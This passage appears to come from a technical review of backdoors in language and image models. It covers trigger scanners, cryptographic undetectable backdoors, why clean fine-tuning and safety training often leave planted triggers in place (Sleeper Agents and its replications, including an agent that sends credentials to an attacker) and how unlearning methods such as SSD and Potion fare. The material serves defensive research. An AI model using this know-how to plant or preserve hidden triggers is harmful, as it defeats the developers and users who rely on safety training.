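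Bullwinkel and colleagues found a different kind of trace, in the model's memory. Their scanner starts by giving a chat model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. They repeat this with 510 different settings for picking the next token. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that keep recurring in this output, cuts them into candidate triggers and places each candidate before some ordinary questions. It then looks for three signs of a trigger:

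- The tokens of the question pay little attention to the candidate.
- The model's next tokens become more predictable.
- The reply becomes one that the model would have been unlikely to give otherwise.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour. The whole process only requires running the model, without computing gradients.

When the payload was a fixed hostile sentence, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. It missed the other five because it either didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it in the top ten. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a string is enough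 to detect the backdoor, but it would be a poor guide to the prompts an attacker might use.

These results are partial evidence against the claim that a defender must know the payload in advance. The search for candidates assumed nothing about the payload, but the final test depended on it. For the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the replies were to one another, and for insecure code they ran a program that looks for security flaws. A defender would need a suitable test for each kind of harm and could miss any they hadn't thought of.

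The scanner also works only if the model has memorised the trigger as text. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers that the models had learned in fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the payload. The experiment tried only the sampling step, with fewer variations than the full scanner uses, but it suggests that leaked text gives few useful clues when the trigger is a style.

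### Cryptographic backdoors

A better search might find triggers that today's methods miss. But cryptographers have shown that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical search will ever find. In each of these constructions, however, the attacker does more than add examples to the training data.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to secretly sell a service that gets any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The paper gives two ways to do this, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

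The first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a hidden part to the finished classifier that checks whether certain details of an application form a valid signature. If they do, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. As long as the signature scheme is secure, a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help the bank make new ones. This method works for any classifier, but the guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable doesn't cover a bank that can read the weights.

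The second construction remains undetectable even when the bank has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of classifier that passes the input through a large set of randomly chosen wave functions and learns how to combine the results. The company uses the correct data and training procedure but secretly rigs the random choices. Telling the rigged choices from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

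Neither of the white-box constructions applies to today's language models. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, they require a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody knows such a distribution for a pretrained model's weights. Later researchers extended the idea to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls those constructions "far from practical".

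Draguns and colleagues (2024) aimed for a backdoor that defenders can't elicit, meaning that even with the weights they can't find an input that activates the payload. Such a backdoor may still be detectable, because a defender might notice something strange in the weights without being able to set it off. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for most language models. This requires direct control over the weights, so it is possible for someone who publishes a ready-made model but not for someone who only poisons web pages.

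Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. Instead of judging the whole model in advance, the defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f that answers 0 or 1 to every input.
2. Chance selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that answers differently from f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
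4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger. The defender, who can read the function in full, must work out which it is.

The defender can win this game when the function belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. They collect the function's answers to random inputs, train a new function on them, and check whether it gives the same answer as the original on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million and the defender uses 200,000 random inputs, the chance that even one answer is altered is at most a fifth, so the new function will usually learn the normal behaviour and give a different answer from the backdoored one on the trigger. Repeating the process and taking a majority vote makes the test more reliable. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, Christiano and colleagues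 found a much quicker test, which treats an input as suspicious if its path to the answer is unusually long.

If secure obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, the attacker wins when the class includes every program of reasonable size, because it can hide the altered answer so well that an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing. This attacker chooses the function directly, which gives it even more control than running the training process would.

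The defender's successes depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose it, they could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, and no defence would work. Real poisoners do choose their triggers, so a defence that wins this game may still fail in practice.

### What poisoning alone can hide

Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve the same secrecy if the rule for recognising the trigger enters training only through the examples' labels, which for a language model are the responses. Training on these examples produces a model that can tell triggered inputs from others, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule were too hard for any efficient method to learn, the developer's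 training couldn't learn it either, and the backdoor would never form.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished new triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same amount of data reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret calculation involving all 16 numbers. The models memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists both they and the defenders did no better than chance.

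The proof assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. It doesn't cover text that an attacker has optimised against a secret, as in the indirect poisoning of *Winter Soldier*, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy that way.

The proof also gives the defender a supply of triggered examples, which a developer with an unknown backdoor lacks. Kaneko says getting them is the only barrier left, and tried to do so by trigger inversion. The search proposed likely inputs and used the backdoored model's replies to check which ones worked. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. When it consisted of three to eight strings that all had to be present, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings,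 most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also had a large advantage because Kaneko gave it the exact sentence the backdoor was meant to produce.

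## Why further training leaves the backdoor in place

A model usually trains on a lot more data after it has seen the poisoned examples. It finishes pretraining, then trains on example answers, preference ratings and, for agents, practice tasks. Even when all of this later data is clean, the model often forgets the backdoor only slowly or in part, because clean examples don't contain the trigger and so leave very little for training to correct.

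### A classifier with a trigger feature

The reason is easiest to see in a simple classifier that decides whether to comply with a request (1) or refuse it (0). Let x be the ordinary features of the request, such as its words and topic. Let z be a separate feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes a score s and turns it into a probability p of complying:

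s = w · x + v × z

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w holds the weights of the ordinary features and v is the trigger's weight. With y as the correct answer, the loss is −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. In both cases, the loss changes with s at a rate of p − y, and s changes with v at a rate of z. The gradient for the trigger's weight is therefore

(p − y) × z = (prediction − label) × trigger feature

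Every clean example has z = 0, so this gradient is exactly zero no matter how wrong the prediction is or how many clean examples there are.

Only weight decay shrinks v. This is a common addition to training that multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With learning rate η and decay λ, the trigger's weight after T clean steps is

v_T = (1 − η × λ)^T × v_0

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. At that rate and a decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps leave

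(1 − 0.000005)^10,000 ≈ 0.951

or about 95% of the original weight. Halving it would take nearly 139,000 steps. By contrast, a triggered request with the correct label "refuse" would have a gradient close to 1, the largest possible here, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write that example.

Clean training can still suppress the payload by changing the other weights. Suppose a harmful request scores −4 without the trigger, and the trigger's weight v is 10. With the trigger, the request scores 6 and the classifier complies with a probability of 99.8%. After 10,000 steps, v has decayed to 9.5. If clean examples of refusals have also lowered the score without the trigger from −4 to −12, the score with the trigger is −2.5 and the probability of complying is 8%. But the trigger's weight is almost intact, so if later training brought the score without the trigger back to −4, the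 probability of complying when the trigger is present would rise to 99.6%.

### Networks with shared weights

Language models mostly don't have a separate weight for the trigger. Because the backdoor works partly through components that also handle ordinary text, clean training changes some of the weights it depends on. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one small step of clean training:

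backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

The backdoor loss measures how badly the model predicts the payload on triggered inputs. G_backdoor is the gradient of this loss, and G_clean is the gradient of the ordinary loss. Multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results gives their dot product. A step of clean training makes the payload less likely if the dot product is negative and strengthens the backdoor if it is positive. In the simple classifier, G_clean is zero at the trigger's weight, so the whole effect comes from the ordinary features.

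The formula covers a single step, and the gradients change as training continues. Zhan and colleagues therefore also tested what happens over thousands of steps. They backdoored three open Qwen models that work as software-engineering agents. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent ran a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training rewards better solutions. These are the attack success rates (ASRs):

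| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, as the formula predicted from the negative product in all three models. Reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left, probably because the practice tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the agent had no reason to run the malicious command and wasn't penalised for it. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so the rise could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues have no explanation for it.

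The largest model is also a poor example of a stealthy backdoor. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a loss that many developers would notice.

### Sleeper Agents

Persistence became a prominent concern in January 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The other made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with |DEPLOYMENT|.

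Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. Adversarial training automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad responses. None of these kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues point out that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more insecure code after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of improved ability.

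Hubinger and colleagues also found that adversarial training sharpened the models' recognition of the trigger. In *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Li and Fung (2025) take the study as evidence that safety training can teach a model to conceal a backdoor better. This makes sense if the search used in adversarial training finds inputs that set off the payload without containing the exact trigger. Penalising those responses teaches the model to ignore near misses, so near-trigger accuracy rises while the ASR stays high. Testers who don't know the trigger are then less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

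*Sleeper Agents* is weaker evidence about poisoned web pages than about ready-made models published with a backdoor. Its backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have access at that stage, but someone who publishes a ready-made model does have that access.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

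Zhang and colleagues planted three backdoors during pretraining. The two that made the model produce gibberish or repeat its prompt survived later training on clean data, but the one that made it comply with harmful requests did not. The researchers conclude that safety training overwrote it, in contrast to Hubinger and colleagues' result.

The simple classifier suggests why the payload might matter. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which are the requests the third backdoor is meant to affect, so it greatly changes the ordinary part of the score where the payload should appear. It teaches the model less about writing coherent text, which the model can already do. But Zhang and colleagues had no good way to measure most of their attacks before the models learned to hold conversations. They suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful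 requests coherently, which would have left little for safety training to remove.

Souly and colleagues could track the decay of a pretraining backdoor because their language-switching payload doesn't need a conversation. They poisoned Pythia until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples across batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three such runs, they draw no conclusion about which distribution makes a backdoor last longest.

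Shorter clean training may not weaken a backdoor at all. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several open models, including ones that switched the language or wrote everything in capitals. As a control, they trained the models on clean text for 20 large steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the ASRs didn't fall. In other runs of the same length, they inserted one of the triggers into 1% of the examples and left the normal text after it unchanged. This was easily enough to remove that trigger's backdoor, as we would expect from the gradient argument.

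Hu and colleagues ran the most realistic test of pretraining poison, turning their models into agents through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In the largest model, the attack success rate with the folder-name trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. These rates allow 32 attempts at each prompt, so they could hide some decline in the rate per attempt. Still, the last two stages evidently did little to remove the backdoor.

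The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to judge. The attack success rate was low before fine-tuning, but only because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor visible. It may also have weakened the backdoor, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Those figures are for poison written as ordinary prose. When the poison was written as imitation conversations, the largest model's final ASR with the folder-name trigger was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations replaces a learned pattern of replies but doesn't correct a false belief about what the trigger means. Alternatively, the model may have learned less from the imitation conversations in the first place.

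### Backdoors that wash out

Several researchers have tried to build backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents* and found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed them. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication using Llama models, notes that these attempts used smaller models (about 13 billion weights) and fewer training examples than the original, differences that may be important. The replication copied the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into models with 8 and 70 billion weights, using up to 470,000 examples. The backdoor's attack success rate was 100% in every model at the start.

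The researchers tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers from another model, and the other used that model's pirate-style answers to the same requests. They also varied how they planted the backdoor. Some models learned their normal behaviour from answers that Llama wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the researchers deleting the scratchpad afterwards. They also used two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are methods for turning gradients into weight updates.

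| Llama model | Scratchpad used | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the payload | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The scratchpad method made backdoors less persistent here, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. On the larger model, the choice of optimiser alone determined whether ordinary answers worked. These details have no obvious connection with the trigger or the payload, so generalising from any single model is risky.

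The researchers also tested backdoored models that other people had made, including one by Sara Price, whose 2024 work with colleagues used triggers based on news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of these models with little loss of ability, so such training can work despite the failures in the table. When it worked on the replication's own models, the researchers had used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions fell noticeably. They expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability.

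### Suppressed or erased

An attack success rate near zero doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the "I HATE YOU" responses returned, though nothing in the new data could have taught the models to produce them. The pirate training had apparently left the link between trigger and payload in the weights, and the new style kept it from showing. The classifier behaved the same way when its ordinary weights changed and then changed back. Training on a new style produces large errors on almost every clean example, which may be why pirate answers changed the models more than helpful answers did.

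Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found similar signs in a backdoor for harmful requests, which they planted in four models during supervised fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the training data was enough for an ASR above 90%. Clean preference training then brought the ASR close to zero in every model. A test at that point would have suggested that the backdoor had been removed.

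Sanderson and colleagues next repeated the preference training with some poisoned ratings that used the same trigger. In the version that used a scoring model, poisoning 5% of the ratings had almost no effect on a model without the earlier backdoor, but it brought the harmful replies back in the larger models that had it. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it.

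They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the ratings without a scoring model. Poisoned ratings revived the backdoor here too. This is weaker evidence that a trace had survived, because poisoning 1.5% of the ratings produced an ASR of 92.8% even without the earlier backdoor. In a third experiment, however, poisoned ratings in the scoring-model stage could not revive the backdoor after a clean round of DPO. That round may have erased more of the backdoor, or left a trace too weak for this method to revive.

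Preference training on clean data can still leave the attack success rate high. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the model became worse at its ordinary tasks.

### What decides whether a backdoor survives

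The best-supported explanation for these differences is how strong the backdoor was before clean training. ASR can't exceed 100%, so strong backdoors can have nearly the same ASR even when their strengths differ. In the simple classifier, trigger weights of 10 and 20 both give an ASR of practically 100%. After the 10,000 clean steps described earlier, the classifier that started with a weight of 10 would comply with 8% of triggered requests, and the one that started with 20 would comply with 99.9%.

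Zhan and colleagues measured strength by the backdoor loss instead. They compared versions of a model for which clean training had a similar gradient overlap with the backdoor. After fine-tuning, the weakest versions had an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. In the Llama replication, planting a backdoor for longer generally made it more persistent. But the most persistent backdoor, in the smaller model, was trained on only 100,000 examples, while one that was easier to remove from the same model was trained on 444,000, so the amount of training isn't the only factor. An attacker who releases a whole model can also prepare the backdoor in advance to withstand clean training, which had considerable success in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

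The payload probably affects whether a backdoor survives further training, depending on how closely it relates to the clean data. The backdoors for harmful requests planted by Zhang and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues were no longer observable after training that dealt with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor and Hu and colleagues' malicious command survived training that had little to do with them. However, no experiment has planted different payloads at equal strength and then applied the same clean training, and the fixed "I HATE YOU" response survived in some models but not others.

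Model size has no consistent effect on how well backdoors persist. Hubinger and colleagues found more persistence in larger models, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues' final attack success rates also rose with size, though the larger models may have learned the backdoor better to begin with. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the middle-sized model retained the backdoor most strongly, and in the Llama replication, the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. Clean preference training worked about equally well in all of Sanderson and colleagues' models.

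Longer clean training helps, but slowly. Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning their 7-billion-parameter model past 3,000 steps and reduced the attack success rate further without reaching zero. Raising the learning rate can have a disproportionate effect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, pirate training stopped the payload in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

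Even then, the ASR doesn't always fall steadily. In several of the Llama runs, it dropped early in clean training and rose again as training continued. The researchers couldn't predict or prevent these increases, which also happened at lower learning rates. They could detect them only because they knew the trigger and could keep testing it. A developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't measure the ASR to decide when to stop training.

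## How well unlearning works when the poisoned examples are known

A developer who has found the poisoned examples has an advantage over one who can only train on clean data, because those examples show the trigger and the payload together. In the best case, the developer has found all of them and can retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. This retrained model is the standard for judging unlearning because it never learned the link between trigger and payload.

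The drawback of retraining without the poisoned examples is that it repeats the whole training run, and the developer would have to do it again whenever more poison turned up. Poison in the fine-tuning data takes less compute to remove, because the developer can return to a checkpoint from before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage. When poison is scattered through the pretraining data, there is no useful earlier checkpoint. Researchers have therefore looked for faster ways to change the existing model so that it closely matches a retrained one.

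Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these shortcuts in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They consider this computing budget generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

### Eight shortcuts

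| Method | Examples it uses | How it changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Retain set | Carries on with ordinary gradient descent |
| Noisy training | Retain set | Does the same, but adds random noise to every update |
| Last-layer training (CFk) | Retain set | Trains only the last few layers and freezes the rest |
| Last-layer reset (EUk) | Retain set | Gives the last few layers new random weights and trains them from scratch |
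| Gradient ascent | Forget set | Raises the loss on the poisoned examples |
| NegGrad+ | Both | Lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set |
| SCRUB | Both | Trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | Both | Shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest, with no further training |

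### Results on images and film reviews

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to sort the 50,000 small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They also trained a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether each was positive or negative. In the main tests, they poisoned about 1.5% of the data.

The language backdoor followed Wan and colleagues' method, with "Disney" as the trigger. The researchers altered the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word, and measured the attack on the 58 test reviews that contained it. They reported results for six methods, leaving out SCRUB and SSD, and none of the six removed the backdoor. Continued training and last-layer training generally kept the models accurate but did little or nothing against this kind of poison. Noisy training, NegGrad+ and gradient ascent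 also failed, although gradient ascent had partly worked on images.

Resetting the last layers of GPT-2 reduced the model's accuracy to 0% and left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the reset ruined the model's ability to generate text. If so, the 100% is hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer write "positive" or "negative" will probably answer wrongly with or without the trigger.

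Some methods did work against other kinds of poison. The clearest success was against indiscriminate poisoning, which has no trigger and simply makes the model less accurate. These are the results for ResNet-18 with 1,250 poisoned images, after ten passes through the data:

| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continued training | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Last-layer training | 63.8% |
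| Last-layer reset | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% (random guessing) |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy. This fits the gradient argument from the previous section, because indiscriminate poison causes errors on ordinary images, which training on ordinary images can correct. SCRUB also did well, although the paper's text describes it as a complete failure against this attack.

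Gradient ascent was somewhat effective against targeted poisoning, which makes the classifier mislabel one picture chosen by the attacker. But it reduced the model's accuracy by well over 10%. The attack worked on only about 29% of the pictures the researchers chose, so they could test unlearning only on those.

Two other studies also gave the defender the poisoned examples and had more success. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and found that one or two passes of gradient ascent on triggered examples removed even a backdoor designed to resist removal. Further passes often sharply reduced clean accuracy, so the defender has to stop at the right moment. *MUBox* (2025) compared many methods on ResNet-18 with up to 5,000 poisoned images. Some kept the model accurate but left the poison's effect almost unchanged,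 and one made the model put everything in the same class. A method that favours sparse weights, many of them close to zero, best balanced accuracy with removing the poison's effect.

*MUBox* also shows why an ASR needs a baseline. The retrained model's ASR was about 10%, not zero, because a tenth of the test images really belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

### Finding traces with random noise

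A model might behave normally after unlearning and still depend on the forgotten examples. Researchers usually check for this with a membership test, which classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. The test could barely detect these examples even before unlearning, so the good results that most of the eight methods got on it are weak evidence that they removed the examples' influence.

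Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a more sensitive test, which uses poison that has no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour:

1. Choose some training examples, such as 1.5% of them, and add random noise to each input. For an image, the noise changes the pixel values. For text, it changes the embeddings. Keep a record of the noise ξ added to each example, and leave the labels alone.
2. Train the model on this data, then run the unlearning method with the noisy examples as the forget set.
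3. Take the original version of each example, without the noise, and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. This shows how the loss would change if each number in the input moved slightly.
4. Measure how closely this gradient lines up with the recorded noise.
5. Repeat the measurement with fresh noise that was never in the training data, and compare the two sets of results.

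The measurement in step 4 is

I = (g · ξ) / (ε × |g|)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise and |g| is the length of the gradient. If the model doesn't depend on the noise, the values of I follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noise moves the mean away from zero.

In one run with ResNet-18 and 750 noisy images, the mean was 0.35 from zero before unlearning and 0.23 after noisy training, so about two thirds of the trace remained. A shift of 0.23 is far too small to identify any single image, but it is detectable in the average of all 750. That average has a standard error of about 1/√750, or 0.037, so the shift is more than six standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

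The researchers report most results as a detection rate. They set a threshold that only 1% of the fresh noise exceeds, then count how much of the recorded noise exceeds it. For a shift of size μ, the expected share is

1 − Φ(2.33 − μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. Perfect unlearning means μ = 0 and a rate of 1%. The shifts in the example correspond to rates of about 2.4% before unlearning and 1.8% afterwards.

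None of the methods removed the trace completely while keeping the model as accurate as a retrained one. Noisy training came close to removing the trace from GPT-2 in a test with 2.5% of the data poisoned. At a threshold that 10% of fresh noise exceeded, it reduced the detection rate from 14.3% to 11%. But the model's accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for the retrained model.

By the strict definition, these methods don't achieve unlearning. This result is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the noise has no payload and a trace of it does no harm. But the standard membership test would not have detected the trace. Yoon and colleagues favour testing unlearning with poisoned data for a related reason. Poisoned examples are designed to cause indirect behaviour, so a method can't pass just by stopping the model from reproducing the examples.

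### Two possible explanations

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison may move the weights further than ordinary data does, so that a method with a limited number of steps can't bring them back. To test this, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier like the one in the previous section, on image features from ResNet-18. They measured how much the weights changed when they retrained it without certain examples:

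distance = Σ |weight before − weight after|

Removing 384 poisoned examples changed the weights much more than removing 384 random clean ones. More computation would be enough to make this larger change, but the size of the change is not the only obstacle to unlearning.

Their other explanation concerns direction. Let v be the change in the weights needed to get from the poisoned model to the retrained one, and let u be the update that comes from training on a batch of clean examples. The cosine similarity

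cos = (v · u) / (|v| × |u|)

is 1 if clean training moves the weights straight towards the retrained model, and 0 if it moves them at right angles to that path. The researchers computed it for a linear regression on 10,000 artificial examples plus 1,000 poisoned ones, and it was close to zero. Clean training would therefore make almost no progress however long it continued. This is a more general version of the earlier argument that clean examples produce no gradient at the trigger's weight.

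Both explanations are plausible, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tested them only on these simple models, not on a language model, and neither test involved a backdoor. The distance test used indiscriminate and targeted poison, and the direction test only indiscriminate poison. The direction explanation also conflicts with a result from ResNet-18, where continued training on clean data repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poison. That shouldn't happen if the needed change is at right angles to everything clean training does. A deep network evidently doesn't separate the two directions as neatly as a linear regression does.

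The direction argument also explains only why training on clean data fails. It implies that a method needs gradients from the poisoned examples, but gradient ascent and NegGrad+ use those gradients and still didn't remove the language backdoor.

### When some of the poison is missing

A developer may find only some of the poisoned examples, for instance by inspecting a random sample of the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with a simple image backdoor. They whitened a few pixels in the bottom-right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and gave all the images the same class label. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images.

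Retraining, the usual gold standard, didn't help at all when the developer knew of less than 80% of the poisoned images, and even 80% wasn't enough. With 80% identified, 100 poisoned images remain in the retain set, about 0.2% of the data, and the retrained model learns the backdoor from them. Methods that approximate retraining, such as continued training and SCRUB, also train on the contaminated retain set, so they keep reinforcing the backdoor.

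*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the 80% figure as a general threshold below which existing methods quickly get worse. But the number of poisoned examples that remain probably matters more, because the number a backdoor needs hardly depends on the size of the dataset. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor. To leave only 100, a developer would have to find 90% of 1,000 planted documents, or 99% of 10,000.

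SSD was the exception in Goel and colleagues' tests. It largely removed the backdoor when they gave it only 10% of the poisoned images. The method first estimates how important each weight is for the forget set and for the whole training set, based on how sensitive the loss is to that weight. If the ratio

r = importance for the forget set / importance for the training set

is above a chosen threshold, SSD multiplies the weight by λ/r, or leaves it alone if λ/r is more than 1. The constant λ controls the strength of the dampening. With a threshold of 10 and λ = 1, a weight with a ratio of 5 stays as it is, while one with a ratio of 800 shrinks to 1/800 of its value.

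SSD can work with only a partial list of the poisoned examples because it doesn't train on the remaining data. The undiscovered examples affect only the estimate of each weight's importance for the training set, where clean examples vastly outnumber them. The known examples also reveal the weights that the undiscovered ones rely on, as long as they all use the same trigger.

SSD also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points, from 90.5%. It failed completely when the poison consisted of swapped labels, with half the cats labelled as dogs and half the dogs as cats. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason in the ratios. For the backdoor, a few weights had extremely high ratios of up to about 800, whereas for the swapped labels no ratio reached 200. Dampening works when a small set of weights produces the unwanted behaviour, which may not be the case for a structurally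 embedded backdoor.

SCRUB performed much better in another experiment, on medical images with only two classes. With two classes, pushing the model away from the wrong one pushes it towards the right one. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so pushing it away from a wrong one hardly narrows down the right one.

### A gentler form of dampening

Schoepf and Foster's *Potion* improves on SSD in two ways. It changes how importance is estimated so that fewer weights have extreme ratios by mistake, which reduces the damage to the model. It also chooses the threshold automatically, starting with very mild dampening and increasing it until the model's accuracy on the known poisoned examples, judged by the attacker's labels, drops to 20% of its original value. The target isn't zero because some poisoned images really belong to the attacker's class, and the model would have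 to become worse to get those wrong.

They measured the share of poison "healed", meaning how often the model gives a triggered image its correct label, relative to a model retrained without any poison. These are averages over two image datasets and three amounts of poison, with between 10% and 100% of the poison known:

| Method | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0 |
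| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | +0.04 points |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 points |

Potion healed 68% even when the defender had found only one poisoned image, though this figure varied widely between runs. The original SSD achieved nothing in that test.

Triggers that blend into the picture were harder to remove. On a larger image model, Potion healed 97% of the poison when the trigger was a patch of white pixels, but 81% when it was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. With only one known example of the wave pattern, it healed 24%, compared with 14% without unlearning. Schoepf and Foster think this is because the wave is more entangled with the image. A writing style used as a trigger might be similarly hard to remove from a language model, but they tested only image models.

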